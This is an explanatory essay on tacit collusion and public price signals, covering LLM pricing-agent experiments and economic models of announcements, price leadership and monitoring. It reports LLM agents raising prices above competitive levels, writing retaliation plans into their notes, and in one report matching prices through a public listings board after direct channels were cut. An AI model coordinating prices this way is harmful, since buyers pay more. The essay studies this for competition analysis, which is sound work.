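# Public signals and tacit collusion among AI pricing agents

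## Pricing agents, collusion and public signals

Collusion is coordination among competing sellers that raises their profits at the expense of their customers. In the familiar version, sellers meet in secret, agree on a price and watch each other for cheating. Sellers can also keep prices up without meeting if each can see what the others charge and expects them to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists have written about this second version, called tacit collusion, since the middle of the twentieth century. It has become a practical concern again because many firms now let software set their prices, and some of that software runs on large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

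The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) describes a pricing algorithm as one that sets or recommends prices using data on customers or market conditions. Fairly small surveys by several competition authorities suggest that online sellers often use software that adjusts prices and software that tracks rivals. The self-learning pricing programs that economists studied first learn by trial and error and need a long, costly training period. LLMs are already trained and take instructions in ordinary language, which is why Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, consider them more plausible for real use. They list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among businesses that recently adopted generative AI for pricing.

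### One round of an agent's work

An LLM pricing agent is a large language model that receives market data and a goal and repeatedly sets a seller's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simple experiment in which four sellers compete and a separate model sets the price for each.

In every round, the experiment's program sends each model two pieces of text. The first never changes. It names the firm the model prices for, instructs the model to maximise that firm's cumulative profit over the long run, and states that there are four firms, a cost of 1.00 per unit, prices between 0 and 5, and an unknown number of rounds. The second is updated each round. It contains a table of the last 20 rounds, with all four firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profit, followed by the model's two notes from the previous round, a "plan" and an "insight" of at most 40 words each.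 The model replies with a price and two new notes. The program then calculates each firm's sales from the four prices, adds a row to the table and starts the next round.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so only the table and the notes connect round 27 with round 26. In the sample message that Lee prints to show the format, the plan is to hold the price at 2.10 and to match, within one round, any rival that drops below 2.00. This plan is a rule of retaliation, and the model's next call starts from it.

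The instructions do not mention coordination, undercutting or the rivals' strategies. The agents never see the formula that turns prices into sales, and they cannot write to each other. Fish and colleagues built their earlier two-seller experiment in much the same way, with a table of 100 rounds, and did not tell the agents that the competitor was a computer program. In both designs, prices are the only information that passes between sellers.

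### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when sellers hold prices up after communicating and agreeing to do so. It is tacit when they hold prices up without an express agreement, because each expects the others to respond to its price. At a 2017 roundtable on algorithms, the OECD similarly described tacit collusion as coordination without communication, through recognition of "mutual interdependence". *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, in which explicit collusion can use a side channel of messages, while tacit collusion can use only public market information.

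The two versions agree on secret chats and price lists, but they differ on a chief executive who tells reporters that prices in the industry ought to rise. The OECD's wording would seem to exclude the remark from tacit collusion because it is communication, while the other wording would include it because it is public information. Much of the difficulty with public signals comes from this difference. Competition law adds to the difficulty because it generally requires an "agreement" and gives that word its own meaning.

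Research on algorithms often uses "collusion" more loosely. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any case in which learning algorithms produce supracompetitive prices or profits, meaning ones above the competitive level, without a human having designed them to. This is a sensible way to measure harm to buyers, who pay the same whatever the cause. But a high price alone doesn't show that sellers are responding to each other. They might keep prices high from inertia, or because none of them has tried a lower one. Evidence of tacit collusion in the strict sense has to show that rivals would react to a price cut. Fish and colleagues tested for this separately and found that, on average, their agents lowered prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's increase, with the response fading over several rounds.

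### Messages, announcements and posted prices

A channel is any way that one seller's information or intention reaches another seller. The channels that matter for pricing differ in who can see them and how much they cost to use.

Firms classically collude through private messages, whether in a meeting, by phone or, between software agents, over a chat line. In *Collusion in Plain Sight*, the economist Joseph Harrington writes that a cartel usually begins when one firm decides that competition is too intense. It then has to convey this to its rivals so that they all share an understanding that they will compete less. A secret meeting does this best, but it exposes the firms to almost certain prosecution if evidence of it comes out. *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices* (Harrington, 2022) notes that competition law everywhere prohibits competitors from privately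 sharing their price intentions. Firms therefore have a reason to look for a substitute for private communication.

One substitute is the public announcement, a statement about prices, output or rivals that anyone can see, including competitors. Duso, Harrington and colleagues give the examples of trade press interviews and earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Such statements are usually cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to make and bind no one, so an executive can predict higher prices and then cut them. Announcements are harder to forbid than secret meetings because they also have honest uses, such as giving investors forecasts and warning customers of price rises. Competition lawyers use the term "facilitating practice" for conduct that makes coordination easier but falls short of an agreement on price, such as announcing rises well in advance. EU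 law also recognizes the "concerted practice", which is coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces competition with cooperation.

A posted price is one that buyers can buy at now and that rivals can also see, such as the sign at a petrol station, a product page or a row in Lee's table. Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø (2018), in a research report for the Norwegian competition authority, separate advertisements of current prices from announcements that firms make before they act, and examine the announcements. Private messages and public announcements are both message channels because they carry words, whereas a posted price is an offer. A seller that posts a high price while its rivals stay low loses customers until the others follow or it retreats, so the signal costs money to send. When the others do follow, economists call it price leadership. Unlike a promise, a posted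 price is also a record of what a seller has actually done. It has to be visible to somebody, because buyers need it in order to buy.

### A market with four sellers

The temptation to undercut and the patience needed to resist it both depend on the market, so we will use Lee's market as an example. It has four sellers and extends a two-seller model that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used in 2020 to study self-learning algorithms.

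Imagine a crowd of buyers, each of whom buys one unit from one of the sellers or buys nothing. The four products are equally good, but tastes differ, so a seller that charges a little more than its rivals keeps some of its customers. A lower price draws buyers from the other sellers and also from among those who would otherwise have bought nothing. In symbols, if seller i charges pᵢ, the share of the crowd that buys from it is

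qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₃)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₄)/0.25) + 1]

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. The top of the fraction measures how attractive seller i's offer is. The bottom adds up the attractiveness of all four offers, plus 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 2 stands for the quality of the product. The 0.25 governs how readily buyers switch: at this value, a seller that charges 0.10 less than a rival sells about one and a half times as much. Each unit costs 1.00 to supply, so profit per round is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

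The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Here it is 1.33, and each seller earns 0.0815. The monopoly price, which a single owner of all four sellers would choose, maximises their joint profit. It is 2.05, with a profit of 0.2011 per seller. If all four start at 2.05 and each switches to the price that would be most profitable if the others kept theirs, prices drop to about 1.60. Repeating this step lowers them to 1.42, 1.35 and 1.34, until they settle at 1.33. With only two sellers, the competitive price would be higher (about 1.47) and the monopoly price lower (about 1.93), so four sellers have more to gain from collusion than two.

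The collusion index expresses any outcome as a share of the gap between those two profits:

collusion index = (average profit per seller − 0.0815) ÷ (0.2011 − 0.0815)

This measure is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit. The table applies the demand formula to four cases in which all sellers charge the same price.

| Price charged by all four | Share of buyers per seller | Share who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
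|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.246 | 0.017 | 0.0815 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.238 | 0.048 | 0.143 | 0.51 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.191 | 0.237 | 0.2011 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.017 | 0.932 | 0.034 | −0.40 |

Sellers collect half of the extra profit by raising prices only a little over a third of the way from 1.33 to 2.05, so price rises that look modest can be very profitable. The index also falls below zero when prices are extremely high. At 3.00, almost everyone has stopped buying and sellers do worse than under competition, even though the price is far above the competitive level. A low index should therefore be read alongside the prices that produced it. In Lee's single-model markets, the average index ranged from −0.15 to 0.79, and the market with the highest prices had the lowest average.

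### The temptation to cheat

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and one of them considers a cut to 1.60 for a single round. The calculation uses the unrounded monopoly price, 2.054. Each of the three loyal sellers then has an attractiveness of exp(−0.054/0.25) = 0.806, and the cheater has exp(0.40/0.25) = 4.953. So the cheater's share of the buyers is

4.953 ÷ (4.953 + 3 × 0.806 + 1) = 0.592

and its profit is 0.60 × 0.592 = 0.355, up from 0.2011. Each loyal seller's profit falls by half, to about 0.10. A cut to about 1.60 is the best available. Lee gives the example of a deeper cut, to 1.50, which brings in 0.34.

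If sellers set prices only once, they would all reason this way and could not sustain a price of 2.05. Repetition changes the calculation because the others can retaliate against a price cut. In the simplest form of retaliation, a trigger strategy, each seller charges 2.05 as long as all the others have done so, and switches permanently to 1.33 after any cut. The threat is credible because, when all sellers charge 1.33, none can do better by changing only its own price.

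Whether the threat deters depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that a seller puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. A seller that stays loyal earns 0.2011 in every round, which is worth

0.2011 + 0.2011δ + 0.2011δ² + … = 0.2011 ÷ (1 − δ)

A seller that cheats earns 0.355 once and 0.0815 ever after, which is worth

0.355 + 0.0815δ ÷ (1 − δ)

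Cheating does not pay when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815) = 0.1539 ÷ 0.2735 ≈ 0.56

The required discount factor, about 0.56, is low. A firm that resets its price daily and discounts the future only at an interest rate of 5 percent a year has a discount factor above 0.999. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the market survives to another round. In that case, a seller would have to expect a 44 percent risk of closure each round before cheating became attractive.

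A milder punishment deters cheating only if the discount factor is higher. When rivals go down to 1.33 for two rounds and then forgive, it has to be at least 0.74. One round of punishment is never enough, because the cheater gains 0.154 and loses only 0.120. A seller with no interest in future profit ignores the threat. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested this by pairing an LLM agent that had a discount factor of 0.95 with one told to maximise only immediate profit, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The short-sighted agent planned to undercut, and the pair had trouble sustaining high prices.

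The 0.56 is a benchmark for the market. It does not describe how Lee's agents reason, since they do not know the demand formula and could not calculate the number. It also does not explain how sellers would reach 2.05. The same threat, with the same patience, can hold all four sellers at any common price between 1.33 and 2.05, such as 1.60 or 1.80, and the calculation does not determine which. Sellers need a way to settle on a price and a way to see whether the others are keeping to it. Private messages work well for settling on a price. Posted prices let sellers check on each other, and may also help them settle on a price.

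Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which agents that had lost every direct means of communication still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. What would someone have to remove to stop such agents from coordinating, and what else could regulators, marketplaces and sellers do?

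## How a public announcement or a price rise can coordinate sellers

The threat of retaliation can sustain a price of 1.60 or 1.80 as well as 2.05, so no seller knows which higher price the others would accept or who should go first. As a result, sellers can remain at 1.33 even when all of them would prefer a higher price. Economists call this the selection problem. A signal helps to solve it by singling out one price. Once a seller has publicly announced 1.80, or started charging it, every seller knows that the others have noticed, so 1.80 becomes the obvious candidate even though 1.75 or 1.85 would have worked about as well.

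Sellers who expect each other to follow price rises can coordinate, but only partly. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, analysed firms that all know their rivals will at least match a price rise, but don't know who should lead or at what price. Their price settles below the best one that collusion could sustain. Firms could close that gap by talking privately, and may close some of it through public statements.

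### Three kinds of announcement

In his later study of public announcements, Harrington compares collusion to a contract with "if–then" clauses. The contract sets an outcome, such as a high common price. Firms reward a rival that complies by keeping their own prices high, and punish one that doesn't by returning to competition. Cartels that meet in private can add sales quotas, checks on each other's figures and compensation payments. A public statement cannot convey that much detail, but simple collusion doesn't need it. Harrington sorts announcements that refer to rivals into three classes, each of which supplies a different part of the contract.

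| What a firm announces | Illustration | Part of the contract it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it will respond to rivals | "If a competitor raises its price, we will match it" | The reward or the punishment | Often the price itself |
| What the industry should do | "All of us need to cut capacity" | The outcome | How much each firm should cut |
| What rivals will do | "We expect this price war to end soon" | Confidence that others will comply | Whether it is an invitation at all |

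A firm can reward a rival for raising its price first by promising to follow, so that the rival is not left alone at a high price. It can also raise its own price and threaten to punish rivals that don't join by reversing the rise. Either statement settles who leads and who follows, so the leader only has to pick a price that the others would find worth following. The others need not match it exactly, since all the firms can gain if the prices are close.

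Records from the airlines AirTran and Delta show unusually clearly how such a statement can change a rival's beliefs. In 2008 AirTran's chief executive told analysts that the company would rather follow than lead on charging for a first checked bag, but would strongly consider a fee if Delta introduced one. A Delta executive then raised the estimated chance that AirTran would match the fee from 50 to 90 percent. This changed Delta's central forecast for the fee from a loss of $46 million to a slight gain, and Delta adopted the fee within days, though it had already been studying the idea and might have introduced it anyway.

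Recommendations to the whole industry tend to be vaguer. Executives who call for "discipline" on capacity rarely give a number, so a firm that cuts deeply may find that its rivals have cut very little. Harrington expects firms in this position to start with small cuts and extend them only when others do the same. Praising rivals' restraint or complaining about their low prices can also work as a recommendation.

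Forecasts could in principle be more precise. A prediction that prices will rise by 5 percent next quarter gives every seller a target, and it may come true only because someone made it. Harrington knows of no documented case in which a forecast started collusion by itself. In his examples, forecasts reinforce earlier appeals. American pork producers, for instance, predicted lower supply after a competitor had publicly called for cuts. Harrington has worked as an expert for buyers suing pork producers, so his reading of that episode is not neutral.

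### When rivals can believe cheap talk

These statements are cheap talk, so it isn't obvious why a competitor would believe them. *Signaling and Article 101 TFEU* (Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø, 2016), a paper on the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, applies two tests from game theory. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, does best by doing what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is telling the truth.

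Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø's main example has two firms that each charge 100 or 50. If both charge 100, each earns 1,000, and if both charge 50, each earns 100. If only one charges 50, it earns 1,500 and the other earns nothing. A firm that announces a price of 100 wants its rival to charge 100 whatever the firm itself plans to do, and if the rival believes the announcement, the firm does better by charging 50. The announcement therefore changes nothing in a single round. Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø conclude that competition authorities worry too readily about announced price intentions.

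That conclusion leans heavily on the single round. Sellers who meet again and again choose between plans. Suppose that the two firms have a discount factor of 0.9 and that each considers two plans: to charge 50 always, or to start at 100 with the trigger strategy, going down to 50 for good if the rival undercuts. With the same profits per round, a firm's total discounted profit is:

| The firm's plan | Rival starts at 100 and retaliates | Rival always charges 50 |
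|---|---|---|
| Start at 100 and retaliate | 10,000 | 900 |
| Always charge 50 | 2,400 | 1,000 |

Now each firm does best by choosing the plan it expects the other to choose. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø accept that talk can work very well in such games. The announcement "we will charge 100 for as long as you do" has become self-committing, because a firm that is believed earns 10,000 by keeping its word and 2,400 by breaking it.

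The announcement is still not self-signalling. A firm that intends to charge 50 forever would also like its rival to try 100, since it would then earn 2,400 instead of 1,000. Cheap talk can therefore help patient sellers agree on a price and a date if they already trust each other's patience, but it cannot prove patience to a rival who doubts it. Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø point out that a short-sighted firm would always want to pass for a patient one.

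The setting can make a statement somewhat more credible. In its case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, the US Federal Trade Commission argued that a rival might trust a remark on an earnings call more than a private one, because securities law forbids misleading investors.

### The cost of going first

A seller can also show that it is serious by raising its price, because a rise that nobody follows loses money. The four-seller market that Lee used gives an idea of how much. Suppose that all four sellers charge 1.33 and one of them moves to 2.05. As in the earlier calculation, the sums use the unrounded prices, 1.331 and 2.054. Each seller that stays put has an attractiveness of exp(0.669/0.25) = 14.53, and the leader's falls to 0.806. The leader's share of the buyers is

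0.806 ÷ (0.806 + 3 × 14.53 + 1) = 0.0178

and its profit is 1.054 × 0.0178 = 0.019, down from 0.0815. The same formula gives the profits when some of the rivals follow.

| Rivals that follow to 2.05 | Profit of each seller at 2.05 | Profit of each seller still at 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.106 |
| One | 0.027 | 0.152 |
| Two | 0.047 | 0.268 |
| All three | 0.201 | – |

The leader earns less than its competitive profit until the last rival has raised its price too. That rival has the most to gain from keeping its price low, since it earns 0.268 a round by doing so, more than it would at the monopoly price. It will raise its price only if it expects the others to abandon the attempt if it does not follow.

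If all three do follow after one round, the leader has lost 0.063 and gains 0.120 in every round from then on, so it recovers its loss in the next round. Even a small chance of success can justify an attempt. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 that would retreat after one failed round should try if it sees about a 3 percent chance that all three will follow and stay. The leader loses less with a smaller increase. Moving alone to 1.60 reduces its profit only to 0.060, and if everyone follows, each seller earns 0.143.

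Based on these numbers, raising the price first seems worth the risk, but waiting for a rival to do so seems better. While only the leader charges 2.05, each rival earns 0.106, which is 30 percent more than before.

Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, modelled this waiting game with two sellers. Each seller is either patient or short-sighted, and only the seller itself knows which. A short-sighted seller always charges the low price. A patient one raises its price in each round with some probability, q. The rise reveals that it is patient, and if its rival is patient too, both charge the high price from then on. A round in which nobody raises the price is mildly bad news. A seller that thought its rival patient with probability α now puts that probability at

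α(1 − q) ÷ (1 − αq)

which is lower. As the sellers grow more pessimistic, q usually falls as well. It never reaches zero, so patient sellers never quite give up, but it can fall so fast that collusion never begins.

In one of their examples, each seller gets 1 when both prices are high and 0 when both are low. When the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets 2 and the other loses 1. The discount factor is 0.8, and each seller initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is patient. A patient seller then raises its price in the first round with a probability of only about 0.08. Even if both sellers are patient, there is a 36 percent chance that they never collude.

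If the loss from leading alone is 0 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same, a patient seller raises its price with a probability of 0.34 in every round, however long it has waited. Two patient sellers are then certain to start colluding eventually, and the chance that neither has raised its price after five rounds is below 2 percent. In this model, the cost of leading is what can permanently prevent willing sellers from colluding.

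In *Collusive Price Leadership* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1990), one firm announces a price change and its rivals match it. If one firm knows much more about the market than the other, the less informed firm prefers to follow, so a leader emerges without anyone appointing it. The paper also finds that buyers and sellers together can be worse off under this arrangement than under open collusion. Escobar and Llanes (2016) show that firms in a repeated market can use price cuts as well as price leadership as signals, so a cut is not always an attempt to cheat.

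These theories differ on who profits. In Lee's experiment with language models, the leader earned the least, and Lee cites Rotemberg and Saloner to support this idea. But in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the leader earns more than the follower. The idea fits better with a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, which Lee also cites, where a group of firms keeps the price high and the firms outside it sell more at that price.

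### Making the first move cheaper

The loss of 0.063 applies to one round, so the money lost depends on how long a round lasts. The leader gives up 77 percent of a week's competitive profit if rivals take a week to respond, but less than half a percent of it if they respond within an hour. Slow responses therefore deter sellers from raising prices first. Harrington and Zhao cite evidence from petrol stations in Quebec, where charging two cents a litre more than others for a few hours can cut a station's sales for the day by 35 to 50 percent. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of that risk.

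Fast repricing also gives a cheater less time to profit, so sellers need less patience to keep prices up (the 0.56 condition). It therefore makes a high price easier both to reach and to keep.

An announcement that a firm can withdraw removes the cost. Harrington and Zhao cite US airlines, which announced future fare increases and withdrew them before selling any tickets if competitors did not announce similar ones. In the four-seller market, a seller could announce a price of 2.05 for next week, wait for three matching announcements and cancel if any was missing. It would never have to play a round in any of the situations shown in the first three rows of the table.

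However, an announcement that costs a seller nothing does not commit it to the announced price. A short-sighted seller could match a rival's announcement and then undercut the rival when the new price takes effect. Withdrawable announcements are therefore most useful to sellers that can see each other's actual prices and retaliate quickly, because they can then check whether a rival has done what it announced.

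### List prices that change what buyers believe

Harrington and Ye (2019), in *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements*, explain how a public signal can influence buyers rather than rivals. They start with cartels in industrial goods that agreed only on list prices or a fuel surcharge and left each member free to negotiate the final price with each customer. Competition over discounts should have undone these agreements. Yet more than 40 air cargo companies that coordinated fuel surcharges paid customers over $1.2 billion in damages, which implies that customers had paid too much.

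In one model, two sellers each have either low or high costs, and buyers cannot tell which. Each seller makes an announcement, such as a list price, that suggests low or high costs. Some buyers then negotiate with one seller and others with both. Each buyer sets a maximum price it will pay, and a higher maximum means softer bargaining.

When the sellers compete, a low list price attracts buyers who plan to approach only one seller, but it also makes them bargain harder because they infer that the seller's costs are low. Only a seller with low costs finds this trade-off worthwhile, so under the right conditions list prices accurately signal costs. One condition is that enough buyers approach only one seller. If every buyer approached both, a low list price would attract no extra buyers, so every seller would claim high costs and buyers would learn nothing.

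Colluding sellers exploit this trust by both announcing high costs whatever their costs are. Buyers know that collusion is possible, so they are only partly fooled. Let q now be the probability that a seller has low costs and κ the probability that buyers attach to collusion. After two high announcements, buyers put the chance that a given seller has low costs at

κq ÷ [κ + (1 − κ)(1 − q)²]

If half of all sellers have low costs and buyers put the chance of collusion at 10 percent, this probability is 0.05 ÷ 0.325, or about 15 percent. The true probability for colluding sellers is 50 percent. Buyers therefore accept higher prices than they would if they knew the truth, even though the sellers bid in the negotiations exactly as they would under competition.

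Because buyers raise their maximum price, some deals go through that would otherwise have failed. Harrington and Ye show that this can increase the total gain to buyers and sellers, whereas ordinary price fixing usually reduces it. They assume that buyers live for one period and see no history, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for industrial customers. Real purchasing managers might notice that both suppliers claim high costs year after year, so the model is most convincing where buyers have little reason to suspect collusion.

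### Telling a warning from an invitation

Firms also have ordinary reasons to announce prices and plans. Customers can budget or buy early, suppliers can prepare for larger or smaller orders, and investors provide capital more cheaply when they are less uncertain about future profits.

Duquesne and Brosse, in *Pro-competitive rationale of public price announcements*, develop this defence for markets in which firms announce list prices and then negotiate. They work for Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that advises companies in competition cases. They argue that customers can use announcements to judge future supply. A supplier that expects a shortage announces a price increase, and customers draw on their stocks or arrange imports before supplies run out. When no supplier announces anything, customers infer that supply is plentiful and bargain harder.

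Prices may rise after an announcement under either explanation, so a price rise alone cannot settle the matter. Duquesne and Brosse suggest looking at three other things:

- **The link between list and final prices.** If discounts vary widely between customers and over time, a list price gives rivals little to coordinate on and no way to spot cheating. This is a fair test of coordination between sellers. It would miss the collusion that Harrington and Ye describe, in which high list prices work by making buyers bargain less hard.
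- **Timing.** Honest warnings should cluster before shortages. Colluding sellers have more to gain when there is too much supply, since that is when competition would push prices down. But a real rise in costs can also be a convenient occasion to coordinate, so the size of the increase matters too. Harrington and Ye cite a finding that fuel surcharges on American rail freight exceeded the rise in fuel costs by 55 percent between 2001 and 2007.
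- **Customers' attitude.** Buyers should welcome useful warnings and resist collusion. This test is weaker if they cannot tell which of the two they are getting.

An announcement can convey true information and still harm buyers. Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø describe a model by Blair and Romano in which colluding firms use price announcements to share what they know. If the firms learn about demand, they charge more when demand is high and less when it is low, and consumers lose more from the higher prices than they gain from the lower ones. If the firms learn about costs, consumers gain overall.

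The wording of an announcement is further evidence. Harrington argues that a firm is inviting rivals to collude when it makes its own price depend on theirs, even if investors also find the statement useful. He is stricter about statements on what rivals should do. Investors already know that a firm would like its competitors to charge more, so they learn something from such a statement only if it makes higher prices more likely.

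Forecasts are harder to judge because many people have a legitimate use for them. Harrington would check whether the forecast names a credible outside cause, and whether a firm would benefit from acting as predicted even if its rivals did not. A steelmaker's forecast that prices will rise because iron ore has become more expensive passes both checks. A forecast that a price war will end fails them if the steelmaker's mills are half idle and its costs have not changed.

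## When removing a channel lowers prices in theory

A regulator often can't tell the purpose of an announcement from its wording, so it may prefer a simpler rule that bans all talk about future prices. Whether the ban would lower prices depends mainly on what sellers can still see once they stop talking.

### When rivals' prices are visible

In Lee's four-seller market, every seller sees all four past prices. The threshold of 0.56 came from those prices and the sellers' patience, and messages played no part in it. Suppose the sellers can also chat before each round. A seller that promises 2.05 and then charges 1.60 gives itself away by charging 1.60, and the others would have retaliated without the promise. A seller that promises nothing and charges 2.05 gives them no reason to retaliate. Sellers can therefore sustain the same prices with or without the chat. (Talking would let them toss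 a coin together and act on the result, but any random number that all of them can see would do as well.)

Patient sellers can therefore still sustain any common price from 1.33 to 2.05 when messages are banned. The ban can only make it harder for them to settle on one of these prices, and this theory doesn't quantify how much harder.

Hiding the prices themselves weakens the threat of retaliation, and the textbook view is that this always hurts colluding sellers. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, restate the usual proof. If all sellers see the same signals and act only on those, more precise signals cannot lower the highest profit they can earn, because they could always ignore the extra detail. But how the prices are hidden matters a great deal. Rivals may learn of a price cut late but with certainty, or they may only be able to guess at it from their sales.

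### When rivals find out late

Suppose the other three sellers discover a cut only after L rounds. The cheater then earns 0.355 in each of those rounds and 0.0815 ever after. Cheating does not pay if

0.355 × (1 − δᴸ) + 0.0815 × δᴸ ≤ 0.2011

which simplifies to δᴸ ≥ 0.56. With L = 1 this is the old condition. The discount factor has to be at least 0.87 if detection takes 4 rounds and 0.95 if it takes 12.

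Those numbers are less demanding than they look when converted into calendar time. Sellers that discount the future at 5 percent a year could tolerate a delay of almost 12 years in detecting cheating. If there is also a 20 percent chance each year that the market disappears, they could still tolerate about two years. A longer delay requires a longer price war, because the war must wipe out a larger gain from cheating. After 12 rounds of undetected cheating, even perfectly patient sellers need a war of at least 16 rounds.

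Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, studies real cartels whose members sent each other sales figures that nobody could check at the time. In several cases, reliable figures arrived only about a year later. Spector argues that the early reports help even though a cheater could lie in them, because they let firms return market share, without a price war, to a member that has unexpectedly lost some. A ban on messages could therefore reduce a cartel's profit even if the true figures eventually come out.

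### When rivals have to guess

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, built the standard model of collusion under uncertainty. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. A low price may therefore mean that a rival has produced too much, or only that demand was weak. The firms set a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods before colluding again.

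In this model, no firms cheat, and they all know it. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms have to carry them out, because cheating would become profitable if a slump never led to a price war.

We can put numbers on this in the four-seller market. Suppose sellers cannot see each other's prices, but all of them see the same alarm, such as a sharp fall in a published sales index. In any round the alarm goes off with probability f if everyone is loyal, and with a higher probability d if one seller has cut its price to 1.60. After an alarm, all four charge 1.33 for just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. If they are patient enough for some war to be long enough, then

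collusion index = 1 − 1.29 × f ÷ (d − f)

The 1.29 is the one-round gain from cheating (0.154) divided by the extra profit from collusion (0.120). To deter cheating, a price war has to cost each seller 0.154 ÷ (d − f), and loyal sellers face that cost with probability f in every round.

| Chance of a false alarm (f) | Chance of an alarm after a cut (d) | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 |
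| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.05 is out of reach |

The discount factor does not appear in the formula. Patience offsets a delayed signal because it gives distant punishments more weight, but it does not make a noisy signal more reliable. Noise therefore damages collusion more than delay does. In the last row, the sellers cannot hold 2.05 by this method, however patient they are.

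The sellers could still collude at a lower price. At a common price of 1.60, the gain from cheating is only 0.35 times the extra profit, so with the error rates in the last row they would still capture about a third of the full collusive gain. This estimate is somewhat high, because smaller price cuts are also harder to notice. Noise is therefore more likely to lower the collusive price than to end collusion.

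Sellers may also differ in how well they can see each other's prices. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, collusion requires more patience when one of two sellers has poorer data on its rival's prices, because a seller that can't reliably detect a price cut can't credibly threaten to punish it.

### When each seller sees only its own sales

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same bad news, so they start each price war together. If a seller sees only its own sales and they fall, it doesn't know whether the others have noticed anything or would join in a price war. In that case, messages can raise the prices sellers can sustain.

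In 2016, Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied two sellers that observe neither each other's prices nor sales. They showed that the sellers can get close to the monopoly profit with cheap talk, but that any arrangement without communication falls well short of it. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, extended the limit on cooperation without communication to a wider class of games.

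The proof considers one simple way to cheat. Take any silent arrangement, and let one seller abandon it and charge the same low price forever. Its rivals can react only to what they observe, namely their own sales. Let η be the most by which the cheater's price can change the probability of anything they observe in one round. After t rounds, the chance that the rivals behave differently from how they would have behaved anyway is at most t × η. In the early rounds, then, the cheater collects almost its full gain. By the time the rivals are likely to have reacted, discounting has shrunk the cost. In a simplified version of the argument, retaliation costs the cheater on average no more than

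ε = M × η × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

per round, where M is the most it can lose in a single round. The arrangement survives only if no fixed price would gain a seller more than ε against its rivals' average behaviour. Very profitable arrangements offer cheaters large gains, so a low ε also puts a ceiling on profit.

In the four-seller market, a seller who cheats by pricing at 1.60 gains 0.154 a round and can lose at most 0.355. Silent sellers can therefore hold the price at 2.05 only if η is at least 0.43 × (1 − δ) ÷ δ, where δ is the discount factor. This minimum is 2.3 percentage points when δ is 0.95 and 0.4 points when δ is 0.99.

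Those thresholds are very low. A cut to 1.60 halves each loyal seller's sales, so sales would have to vary enormously for rivals to have almost no chance of noticing. The result probably matters more for a chemical maker with a handful of large, irregular orders than for an online shop with hundreds of orders a day. When a market meets the threshold, this argument no longer rules out silent collusion, though the collusion may still fail.

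Talking helps sellers keep prices high because it lets them compare their sales. When both charge the same high price, their sales rise and fall together, so honest reports match. A seller that has secretly undercut its rival can't tell how much the rival sold, so it doesn't know what false report would match. The sellers start a price war when their reports fail to match too often. For this to work, sales must move together closely when prices are equal and much less closely when they differ. Each seller's own sales must also be a poor guide to its rival's price, or the sellers would not need to talk. Under these conditions, a ban on messages lowers the highest prices sellers can sustain, which it could not do if they could see each other's prices.

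Communication helps firms collude only under some conditions. Gerlach, in *Stochastic Market Sharing, Partial Communication and Collusion*, studies firms that each receive a private, imperfect signal of demand. When demand is low, they can randomly share out the market over time instead of exchanging messages. They gain from communicating only when demand is high, so a ban on communication would affect them only then. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of markets where sellers can collude without communicating and of markets where they can't.

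### When secrecy helps the sellers

Some cartels took trouble to limit what their members learned about one another, although the arguments above assume that colluding sellers want to see more. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so they learned only the total. The plasterboard and copper tube cartels gave their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregates. These firms were already breaking the law, so legal caution does not easily explain the secrecy.

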